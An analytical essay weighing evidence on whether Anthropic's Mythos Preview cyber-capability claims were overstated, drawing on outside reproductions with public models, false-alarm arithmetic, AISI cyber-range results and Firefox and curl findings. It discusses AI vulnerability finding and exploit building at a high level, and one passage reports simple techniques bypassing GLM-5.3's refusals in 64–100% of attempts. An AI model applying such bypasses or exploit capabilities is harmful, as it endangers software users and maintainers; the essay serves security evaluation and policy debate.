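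Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, guessed in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* (2026) that the model was "probably not as bad as they say". He had not used it either, and called his views "bets". He quoted a friend in cybersecurity who suspected the announcement was overhyped and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and what humans had contributed.

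Yet Marcus also credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint". He thinks an unreliable model can still do a lot of damage, and that a less scrupulous company might release the next one. So he wants governments to oversee releases, whether or not Mythos Preview is as dangerous as Anthropic claims.

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, then a researcher at Stanford and an editor at The Gradient, asked OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2 model. He complained that OpenAI had picked its prompts by hand as well as its samples. The best-known prompt describes scientists discovering a herd of unicorns that speak English. A reader is less likely to notice nonsense after such a prompt, and GPT-2's unicorns had one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang also noted that OpenAI had not shown that GPT-2 was better than openly available models such as Google's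 BERT.

Zhang worried about the precedent OpenAI was setting. He did not accuse it of making anything up, and he expected people to believe it because of its reputation, which it had built by publishing work that others could check. But he warned that "even if you do not lie, others will", and that without a way to verify results, nobody could tell false claims from true ones.

A correction to Zhang's essay supports his own point. He had linked to the wrong page of GPT-2's unselected samples. Alec Radford, one of the model's creators, pointed out the mistake, and Zhang revised the essay to say that the unselected samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones. He could change his mind in OpenAI's favour because OpenAI had published the samples.

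Zhang's case for releasing GPT-2 applies less well to Mythos Preview. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once people know about them. He supported heavy restrictions on sufficiently dangerous destructive technologies, and thought a short delay with a fixed end date might be sensible for the most dangerous deceptive ones. GPT-2 was deceptive in this sense. An exploit is not a physical weapon, but it is closer to the destructive kind, because knowing that exploits exist does not make a server safer.

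### What the developer gains from reporting a danger

When a company announces that its model is dangerous, it also advertises that the model is powerful. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, and concludes that the caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt". The article argues that Anthropic had little to lose by creating a buzz while it prepared a commercial version, as long as the model beat its competitors. The members of Project Glasswing started on free credits, but the model costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so a member that comes to rely on it may well become a paying customer.

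Anthropic may have gained political influence too. In April, the US government was fighting the company in court after the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Ten days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) linked the meeting to the importance of Anthropic's tools for the federal government. This shows that a company can benefit when officials believe its model matters to national security, though not that Anthropic exaggerated to get the meeting.

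The conflict of interest can distort an announcement without anyone lying, because it can affect which successes the company describes and how prominently it mentions the failures. The company also has incentives in the other direction, since it gives up sales by withholding its best model and may attract regulation by calling its own product dangerous.

### Was Anthropic short of computing power?

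A more specific suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to offer the model widely in April. The Financial Times, citing "multiple people with knowledge of the matter", reported that the company was holding the model back until it had enough to serve customers. The Decoder, which relayed the report, included no response from Anthropic. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't judge how much they knew or whether they had a reason to embarrass the company.

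Circumstantial evidence supports the account. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suffered several outages and tightened its usage limits at peak hours, and that Mythos was larger and more expensive to run than Opus. OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had made a "strategic misstep" by not securing enough capacity. This claim is weak evidence because OpenAI is a direct rival, but Anthropic declined to answer CNBC's questions about it. An Anthropic spokesperson denied a different accusation, that the company degrades its models to cope with demand.

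Anthropic may have acknowledged the cost itself. *Anthropic's server proble*, a short post by Victoria, says a leaked draft of the company's announcement called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and said Anthropic was working to make it more efficient before any general release. The post is an obscure source for such an important quotation. Publicly, Anthropic said it was rolling the model out cautiously for security reasons, and a second Fortune article (2026) reported both that explanation and the speculation about capacity.

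Safety concerns and a shortage of computing power could both have delayed the public release. When Fable 5 went on general sale in June, it still blocked high-risk requests, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had extensively tested its filters against attempts to get round them. A shortage of computing power might explain why the public had to wait until June, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic still refused those requests once it could serve the public.

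If the Financial Times account is right, the restriction deserves less credit as a sacrifice, because Anthropic would have had to limit access anyway. The restriction also did less harm than it seemed to, since Anthropic could not yet have provided the service to the public. The account has less bearing on the capability claim, because a model can be too expensive to serve and also very good at breaking into software.

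A shortage also would not explain why Anthropic could not let more independent researchers test the model. Ten research groups could each have repeated the OpenBSD search for less than $200,000 in total, under 0.2% of the $100 million in credits Anthropic had promised to Glasswing members.

### How much of the argument survives

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, drew a much stronger conclusion than Khlaaf or Marcus. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, he wrote that people should, at least for now, "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves". He thought early independent tests suggested that Mythos Preview might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks.

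Newport's advice goes too far, because a lack of outside confirmation counts against a claim only if outsiders have had a fair chance to confirm it. In April, most of them had no chance, so their silence was almost no evidence either way. The UK's AI Security Institute did have access, and it reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model was a step up over earlier ones. A reader who had followed Newport's advice would have dismissed a claim that was at least partly right.

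A company's statements are also more credible when it expects people to check them later. Anthropic named flaws in software whose maintainers could contradict it, and it set a deadline for publishing the documents behind its hashes, so outsiders will be able to see if those documents are worthless. Anthropic therefore has a reason to be accurate about the flaws it named, but much less reason to be careful about its claim that there are thousands more.

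Some sceptics have changed their minds without seeing a full test. Ben Thompson wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that after using Fable he could "certainly buy the case" that the cautious rollout was justified. His evidence was mostly his own impression that the model was very capable. This impression is relevant because Anthropic says the security skills emerged from general improvements in coding and reasoning. However, Fable's filters prevent ordinary users from trying those skills directly.

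The lack of outside testing could also mean that Anthropic has underestimated the danger. Schneier and Lie expect the model to do best on widely used software, which resembles its training data, and worst on systems such as medical devices and industrial controls. An attacker who knows one of those fields well might still get much more out of the model than Anthropic's engineers can. They write that roughly 50 organisations cannot replace the expertise of the whole research community. The critics are more worried about this than the company is, so they want wider access for specialists.

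So the third step of the argument is too strong as stated. A poorly tested claim can be true, and it can justify a short restriction with few drawbacks when the possible harm is large. It is much weaker support for a restriction with no end date, or for letting one company decide whose software gets protected first.

Outsiders still have reason to defer less to Anthropic's claims. They can accept that Mythos Preview found the flaws that maintainers have since fixed, and they can give some weight to Anthropic's comparisons with its own earlier models. They have less reason to accept the reported total of serious flaws, or the suggestion that nothing else on the market comes close.

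The developer should also have to help others check its claim, since it asks the public to act on the claim while controlling the only model that could test it. Schneier and Lie call for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Some of this takes time to organise, but a developer could publish the missing figures on attempts, false positives and cost on the day of the announcement. Neither security nor a shortage of computing power is a good excuse for leaving them out, and outsiders can reasonably trust the claim less if the developer does so.

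## Whether cheaper and open models reproduce the published findings

Outsiders could not run Mythos Preview to add the comparisons missing from Anthropic's April post. Instead, between April and June 2026, three security companies and a programmer took flaws that it had found and maintainers had already patched, and tried them on models that anyone can use. Their results seem contradictory, largely because the testers gave the models very different amounts of help.

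### Four tests

AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, published the first test within two days of the announcement, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by its founder, Stanislav Fort. Fort extracted the function (a block of code) that contains the FreeBSD flaw, added some context, such as which data arrives over the network, and asked eight models to look for security problems. Each model got one request and no tools, and all eight flagged the flaw. The smallest, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview.

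The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F, and only GPT-OSS-120b, another open-weight model, recovered the full analysis that Anthropic had published. Kimi K2 recovered most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had done well on FreeBSD, labeled the OpenBSD code "robust".

A reader, Chase Brower, then pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b also reported a vulnerability in the patched version of the FreeBSD function. Fort gave the patched function to the models. Six of them completed three runs each and wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the fix every time.

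In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026), Vidoc Security, which sells a tool for finding flaws, tested two leading commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five of Anthropic's published cases. Both models worked inside opencode, an open-source program that lets a model read files and carry out tasks. Vidoc told the model which file held the flaw. The model planned how to split that file, and a separate agent examined each piece, with permission to open other files.

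GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each had three runs per flaw. Both identified the FreeBSD flaw and a certificate-checking flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. Opus 4.6 also identified the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. On FFmpeg and on wolfSSL, another cryptography library, both models looked in roughly the right area but did not identify the flaw. Overall, the models reproduced the published finding exactly in only half of the runs, less often than the title of Vidoc's post suggests. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

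Semgrep, which sells code scanners, gave five models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Each model received an entire file and a plain request to find the vulnerability, in eight runs on the FreeBSD flaw and eight on the OpenBSD one. The models named the right function as their main finding in three of the 80 runs, and none of those three explanations was complete. When Semgrep supplied only the flawed function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained at least part of the flaw in all of their 32 combined runs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the OpenBSD flaw every time.

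At the end of May, swelljoe (2026) published results in *Will It Mythos?* for nine flaws from Anthropic's public list. SourceForge lists this as the username of Joe Cooper, who is associated with the server-administration tool Webmin. He told each model only which file to inspect, though it could read the rest of the code, and gave it one run per flaw. GPT-5.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo each found four of the nine. One of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models also found four, but it got extra attempts because of software crashes. GPT-5.5 Pro ranks first with two out of the four it attempted, having spent its $100 budget before reaching the other five.

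| Test | What the model received | Models | Runs per model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD | The flawed function and context | 8, mostly open-weight | 1 | 8 of 8 flagged the flaw |
| Fort, OpenBSD | The flawed function and hints | The same 8 | 1 | 1 recovered the full analysis |
| Fort, patched FreeBSD | The repaired function | 6 | 3 | Wrong in 12 of 18 runs |
| Vidoc Security | The file's name; the model split the file into pieces | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 | 3 on each of 5 flaws | Exact match in 15 of 30 runs |
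| Semgrep, whole file | The entire file | 3 commercial, 2 open-source | 8 on each of 2 flaws | Right function as main finding in 3 of 80 runs |
| Semgrep, one function | The flawed function | The same 5 | 8 on each of 2 flaws | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly or fully right in 32 of 32 runs |
| swelljoe | The file's name and access to all the code | Public models from several companies | 1 on each of 9 flaws | Best models found 4 of 9 |

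### Recognising a flaw and finding one

A model that receives only the flawed function doesn't have to search for it. It may also guess that something is wrong, since people rarely ask about a single function for no reason. Someone searching an entire operating system has neither advantage. Semgrep compares the AISLE test to the aftermath of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, when many companies rushed to show that their tools could find the flaw too, though its location was already widely known.

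Whether Opus 4.6 finds a flaw seems to depend heavily on how it searches the code. Two of the companies, Semgrep and Vidoc Security, pointed it to the file containing the same OpenBSD flaw. It missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs, where it read the whole file, but found it in all three of Vidoc's, where it worked through the file in pieces. Some of this gap may come from grading, since Semgrep looked for three separate elements in each explanation, while Vidoc accepted the same core flaw or an equivalent root cause. But most of the gap is probably real, because the model gave eight answers with at least two of the three elements when Semgrep showed it only the relevant function.

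Fort has a reasonable reply to the complaint about hints. A well-designed scaffold picks out promising pieces of code and gives them to the model one by one, so the model will eventually see the flawed function even if nobody knows in advance which one it is. Anthropic's scaffold did something similar when it ranked files by how promising they looked. Likewise, swelljoe argues that naming the file isn't a hint, because auditors normally go through every file.

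This reply works only if the model raises few false alarms about the harmless code it also examines. For the FreeBSD test, Vidoc Security published a prompt for piece 30 of 42. Agents presumably examined the other 41 pieces too, but Vidoc does not say how many false alarms they raised. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a maintainer would have found the real report among the false ones.

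All four tests also share a selection problem. They use flaws that Mythos Preview is known to have found, so it would score nine out of nine on swelljoe's list by definition, however many attempts it had needed. Anthropic ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, and nobody outside the company knows how often it would find the famous flaw there in one run on the right file. Comparing its successes with a single attempt by GPT-5.5 favors Mythos Preview. The list also leaves out any flaws that GPT-5.5 would have found and Mythos Preview missed. But swelljoe kept only flaws that an Opus model could explain when pointed at them, which makes the list easier for public models.

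The samples are also small. A model that fails eight times out of eight could still have a true success rate as high as 31% (at 95% confidence). A model with a 1% chance of success per run would probably fail all eight but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand runs. So the failures Semgrep recorded do not show that Opus 4.6 would have missed the flaws with Anthropic's scaffold and budget. Four successes out of nine are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 73%, and that range assumes the nine flaws are typical.

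Even so, swelljoe's results deserve some weight because they went against his expectations. He suspected that Anthropic was restricting Mythos mainly because it was expensive to run, but he wrote afterwards that every model had done worse than he expected and that he had underestimated how hard the flaws were to find.

### How false alarms add up

Finding all the real flaws is not enough if the model also reports thousands of harmless functions. Let b be the share of functions that contain a flaw, d the share of flawed functions that the model flags, and f the share of harmless functions that it also flags. The share of its alarms that are real is

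b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose one function in 1,000 is flawed (b = 0.001) and the model catches every flaw (d = 1). The models were wrong in two-thirds of the runs on the patched FreeBSD code, so let the false-alarm rate, f, be 2/3. In 1,000 functions, the model would raise one correct alarm and about 666 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 670 would be real.

| False-positive rate (f) | False alarms in 1,000 functions | Share of alarms that are real |
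|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 666 | 1 in 667 |
| 10% | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The first row is only an illustration. Its false-alarm rate comes from one patched function that still closely resembles the flawed version, and the prompt may have encouraged the models to find something wrong. They would probably raise fewer alarms on ordinary code. The figure of one flawed function in 1,000 is invented. But the lower rows show that the problem does not depend on an extreme false-alarm rate, since a model that correctly clears 99% of harmless functions still produces ten false alarms for each real flaw.

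GPT-OSS-120b recognised the patched code in all three runs, but three correct answers are very little evidence and are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 63%. It also failed Fort's easier exercise, which used a short, well-known piece of code that looks vulnerable but is safe. GPT-OSS-120b called the code critical, while the smaller GPT-OSS-20b got it right. Fort found that several cheap models beat much more expensive ones on this exercise, but he ran the original test in May 2025, and Anthropic's newer Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 passed it.

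Fort thinks the unevenness supports his main point. If models make mistakes like these, the value lies in the system that checks their work. He suggests scanning everything with cheap models instead of having one expensive model guess where to look. That lowers the price of scanning but shifts much of the work to checking. If a reviewer needed ten minutes per alarm (another invented figure), checking 667 alarms to find one real flaw would take about 111 hours.

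Asking the same model to check its own answer may not help much. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were each wrong about the patched code in all three runs, so a majority vote among the runs would have confirmed the mistake. An independent test, such as the automatic check for memory errors that Anthropic used, works better. Semgrep points out that a working exploit is stronger proof still. However, keeping only the flaws with working exploits would discard some real ones.

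Building exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most, also helps defenders, because a model that can demonstrate an attack sends maintainers fewer false reports. Fort considers this skill less important for defence than finding, sorting and patching flaws, but the patched-code results suggest that it matters more than he thinks, at least for sorting.

### What AISLE claims, and what it sells

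Fort acknowledged that his test did not show that a small model could search a codebase on its own or build a working exploit. None of the models could run code or use tools. He described their scores as an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He wrote that Mythos Preview was "almost certainly" very capable, but objected that Anthropic had overstated how exclusive the model's capabilities were.

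He did ask the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, after telling them which of the system's usual protections were missing. Most gave sensible answers. He then described a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome. None of the models found the same solution. Several suggested others, but nobody tested them. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Are Mythos’ Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* compares this to asking someone to describe a lockpick instead of making one and testing it.

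AISLE has a commercial interest in Fort's conclusion that the competitive advantage in AI security lies in the system, because its product is a system built around other companies' models. Fort would probably have found it harder to publish the opposite result. However, he released the full transcripts and used models that other people can run. This allowed Brower to find the problem with patched code almost immediately, and Fort added the unfavourable results to his article. Nobody outside Anthropic's programme could have corrected the claims about Mythos Preview in this way.

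In June, Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* made the stronger claim that AISLE's system matched Mythos at discovering zero-days, though not at building exploits. Fort relied on public security advisories, which credit whoever reported each flaw. On FreeBSD, AISLE and Anthropic had three credits each, and AISLE's came after maintainers had fixed the flaw that Anthropic showcased. In OpenSSL's April release, AISLE had five credits, one of them shared with Anthropic.

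These credits answer the main objection to the first test, because nobody had told AISLE where the flaws were. They are good evidence that a company without Mythos can find serious flaws in heavily tested software, but weaker evidence that AISLE's system and Mythos are equally good. Credits depend on where each company chose to look, and Anthropic had many undisclosed findings in other software. AISLE's system is also private, so outsiders can't see how many attempts it made, what they cost or how much its security experts helped, facts that critics also wanted from Anthropic.

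### Newer open-weight models

The April tests used models that were already on the market when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Stronger open-weight models appeared over the summer, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

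In August, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) compared Mythos with 22 other set-ups on 144 confirmed flaws of one type, in which an application lets a user reach someone else's data. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%. Two open-weight models found more: Kimi K3 found 24.4% and GLM-5.2 found 16.0%. About 80% of Mythos's reports were correct, a share close to those of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Two other open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, found fewer flaws than Mythos.

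Semgrep's test is a poor comparison of the models themselves. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which searches for many types of flaw at once, while the other models had instructions for this test. Semgrep also scored Mythos by a different method. GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with one scaffold as with another, a larger difference than any Semgrep measured between models. The test does show that Mythos, as customers received it, was not ahead on every kind of flaw, but it provides little evidence about Mythos's ability to find the memory errors that Anthropic had showcased.

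GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) announced in August, came closest to a full reproduction. According to *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, a Reuters story in The Standard, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits, it reported 54.4% against 78.0%. Nobody had independently verified these scores, but they are consistent with the earlier tests, in which public models came closest to Anthropic's at finding flaws.

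Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that openly available models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. These rates, about 12% and 14%, are far lower than Z.ai's percentages, presumably because ExploitBench also gives credit for partial progress.

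According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of trials on 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic benchmark, and Mythos Preview did so in 6%. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never succeeded. The difference between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is too small to show that either is better, but the older models' failures suggest that the two newer models had gained a new ability. A smaller version of GLM-5.3, given public information about two known flaws, combined them into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

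Anthropic has mixed interests in this comparison. It sells closed models, so it benefits if people fear open ones. But it also had to admit that a competitor had nearly caught up with a model it had described as exceptional, which makes the admission more believable. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.3 and repeat its half of the comparison. Outsiders still depend on Anthropic for the Mythos Preview half, although ExploitBench had verified the transcripts behind Anthropic's earlier results on the benchmark.

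### What reproduction by another model proves

Anthropic's argument for restricting Mythos Preview combined three claims: the model could find and exploit serious flaws, attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, and that help would do a lot of damage. When a public model reproduces a finding, that is evidence against the claim that attackers could not get the help elsewhere. It also makes the claim about Mythos Preview's abilities more believable, because a result that a cheap model can match is plausible for Mythos Preview too, but it does not make those abilities any less dangerous.

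Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers can run an open-weight model privately, where no company can watch them or cut them off. He expects a black market in access to such models. Anthropic's September tests support his concern about safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get round GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. If two models are equally good at breaking into software, the one that anybody can download is more dangerous.

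A restriction prevents less harm if a public model can reproduce the findings. In the break-even example, a restriction that prevented 30% of the harm, at a loss of 3, broke even if the claim had a 10% chance of being true. If attackers can do nine-tenths of that damage with a public model, the restriction prevents only 3% of the harm. At the same loss of 3, it then breaks even only if the claim is certain.

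However, the loss would fall below 3, because excluded defenders could use the public model too. If it gave them nine-tenths of what they were missing, they would lose less by being excluded. Some loss would remain because outsiders still couldn't check the restricted model. The restriction itself would then make little difference to either side, and the need for outside checks would become a larger part of the argument.

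The answer changes if public models reproduce only some of the abilities. Fort argues that public models are already good at finding flaws, which is what defenders mostly need, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is in building exploits. If he is right, restricting Mythos Preview takes little from defenders but denies attackers an ability they can't get elsewhere. If this reduces the loss in the example from 3 to 1 and leaves the 30% unchanged, the restriction breaks even at a probability of 3.3% instead of 10%. AISLE's evidence against Anthropic's publicity could therefore strengthen the case for restricting the model, though less so if defenders need exploits to confirm which flaws are real.

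Some commentators drew broader conclusions than the April tests supported. Schneier and Lie cited AISLE's work as a reason to doubt that the new models were much of an advance. In May, Schneier on Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) described a smaller, cheaper model as "just as good" with more scaffolding. The Decoder wrote in its headline that the myth of Mythos "crumbles", although its article noted that neither AISLE nor Vidoc had ruled out an advantage for Mythos in exploits. A more careful essay, *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, agrees with the sceptics that Mythos was not dramatically ahead of GPT-5.5 on most cyber tasks, but argues that they went too far in their claims about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

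None of the four tests from April to June tried to build a working exploit, so they could not refute the claim that worried Anthropic most. Anthropic's own results on ExploitBench show that exploiting a flaw is harder than triggering it. Every model could trigger the flaws in the benchmark, but none older than Opus 4.6 made any progress towards an exploit within the browser engine's sandbox. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which drew on about fifteen benchmarks, concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. The spring reproductions therefore justified doubt about claims that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but much less doubt about claims that only it could exploit them.

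By the end of September, GLM-5.3 had removed most of that distinction for Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had replaced that model with stronger ones. On Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was still well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. To show that the restriction on Mythos 5 is pointless, a critic would have to reproduce what Mythos 5 can do, and the flaws Anthropic showcased in April are no longer a hard enough test.

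## What people with access to the restricted models found

Some outsiders could run Mythos Preview or see its results directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests on the model. Mozilla used it to examine the Firefox browser's code. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, received a report the model had written about their code. The public also had access to Fable 5 for three days in June 2026, before a US government order led Anthropic to switch it off.

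Mythos Preview was therefore easier to check than its critics assumed in April, although each of these groups could test only part of what Anthropic claimed.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI is a government body, so its evaluation counts as an independent check. Some of its tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

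A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill, while a real attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses for the model to find. One of them, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Average progress is more informative because it includes how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16.

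The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that the model got stuck in the office-computing part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. It therefore gives little support to Schneier and Lie, who expected the model to do worst on industrial control systems.

AISI's ranges had no staff defending the network and lacked security tools that companies often use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens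 per attempt, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was much better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. They are not evidence for or against Anthropic's claim that it found thousands of zero-days, because AISI built the ranges itself.

### Two versions of one model

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" as often as the older version of Mythos Preview had.

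Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explained that outsiders had tested two versions of Mythos Preview, an "early" one from inside Anthropic and the stronger "April" one that Glasswing members received on 7 April. Confusingly, AISI's April post covered the early version, and its May post covered the April version. Some commentators compared GPT-5.5 with the early version and concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. They were roughly right about that version, but Anthropic had given its partners the stronger one.

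The rise from three successes to six is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least three successes over ten attempts each about a quarter of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower" make luck a less likely explanation, since no model had finished that range before.

The difference between versions also limits what anyone can learn from a pre-launch test. If a developer keeps training a model after the evaluators finish, their report describes a weaker model than the one customers get. AISI noted that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model.

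Even with access, AISI was running out of tests that were hard enough. Its set of shorter tasks included six that it thought would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, although AISI had limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. When a model never fails the hardest tasks, we can't tell from its scores how far its ability exceeds the test.

### A clear jump in exploiting flaws, an unclear one in finding them

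Epoch AI's June compilation combined benchmark scores, mostly for building exploits, into a single index, but Epoch did not test the model itself. Since early 2025, the leading models' scores had risen along a roughly straight line. The April 2026 version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of this trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Much of the jump came from four benchmarks, some more independent of Anthropic than others. Anthropic built one of them, a set of 405 Ethereum programs that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Epoch AI took Mythos Preview's perfect score on it from a remark in a post, not from published data. Another benchmark was AISI's cyber ranges, where AISI ran the model itself. Both Anthropic's tests and the government's therefore show a large improvement, so the result is hard to dismiss as marketing.

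Mythos Preview was still far from reliable at carrying out an attack from start to finish. On CyScenarioBench, a test of this ability by the security company Irregular, it succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Epoch AI took these figures from Anthropic's launch post for Mythos 5.

It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for this that was still hard enough to test the best models, so it counted the flaws that 21 organisations with access to the model had publicly recorded. They recorded 142% more high-severity and critical flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May.

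That is a huge increase, but these organisations were also spending far more on the search. They had Anthropic's credits to use, and OpenAI had started its own programme. A company that suddenly scans all its code with a good model will find many old flaws, even if the model is no better than last year's. Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the spending would require giving an older model the same budget and the same code, and Epoch AI's compilation contains no such test.

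The nearest substitute is a private Anthropic benchmark in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to exploit them. Mythos Preview crashed the program 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. If these figures are right, Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws, but not overwhelmingly so.

Several companies in Glasswing praised Mythos Preview. Palo Alto Networks reported that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing leading models in general, including OpenAI's. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Epoch AI warned readers not to treat these companies as neutral, because Anthropic had given them free credits.

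Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mostly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms could save maintainers a lot of checking time, even if the model finds no additional flaws.

### One flaw in curl, 271 in Firefox

Two software projects published detailed accounts of what the model found in their code, and the results could hardly look more different.

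Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but the access never came. Someone who did have the model eventually scanned curl for him and sent a report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, wrote that his security team spent several hours on the five and kept one, which they rated low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour in question, and the last was an ordinary bug. (Epoch AI counted all four as false positives.)

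The report also described about twenty bugs unrelated to security, and Stenberg thought it explained them very well. But he saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than the AI tools he already used, and he called the hype around it "primarily marketing". He added that he could only judge the model's work on curl and that it might be much better on other code.

Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reported 423 security fixes in April from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

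| | curl | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the model | An unnamed person with access | Mozilla |
| Version | Not stated; the report arrived on 6 May | An "early version" |
| Earlier AI scans | Three main tools, leading to 200–300 bug fixes | Opus 4.6, leading to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148 |
| How the model confirmed a flaw | By rereading the source code | By building and running test cases |
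| Vulnerabilities the project accepted | 1 | 271 |

Outsiders can check some of Mozilla's account. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for months, but it published 12 of them early so that others could judge their quality. The number of bugs found with Mythos Preview is harder to verify. Mozilla's public advisories for Firefox 150 put 316 internally reported bugs into three groups. Mozilla attributes 271 of these bugs to Mythos Preview and the other 45 to different methods or models, but readers have to trust it about which bugs are which.

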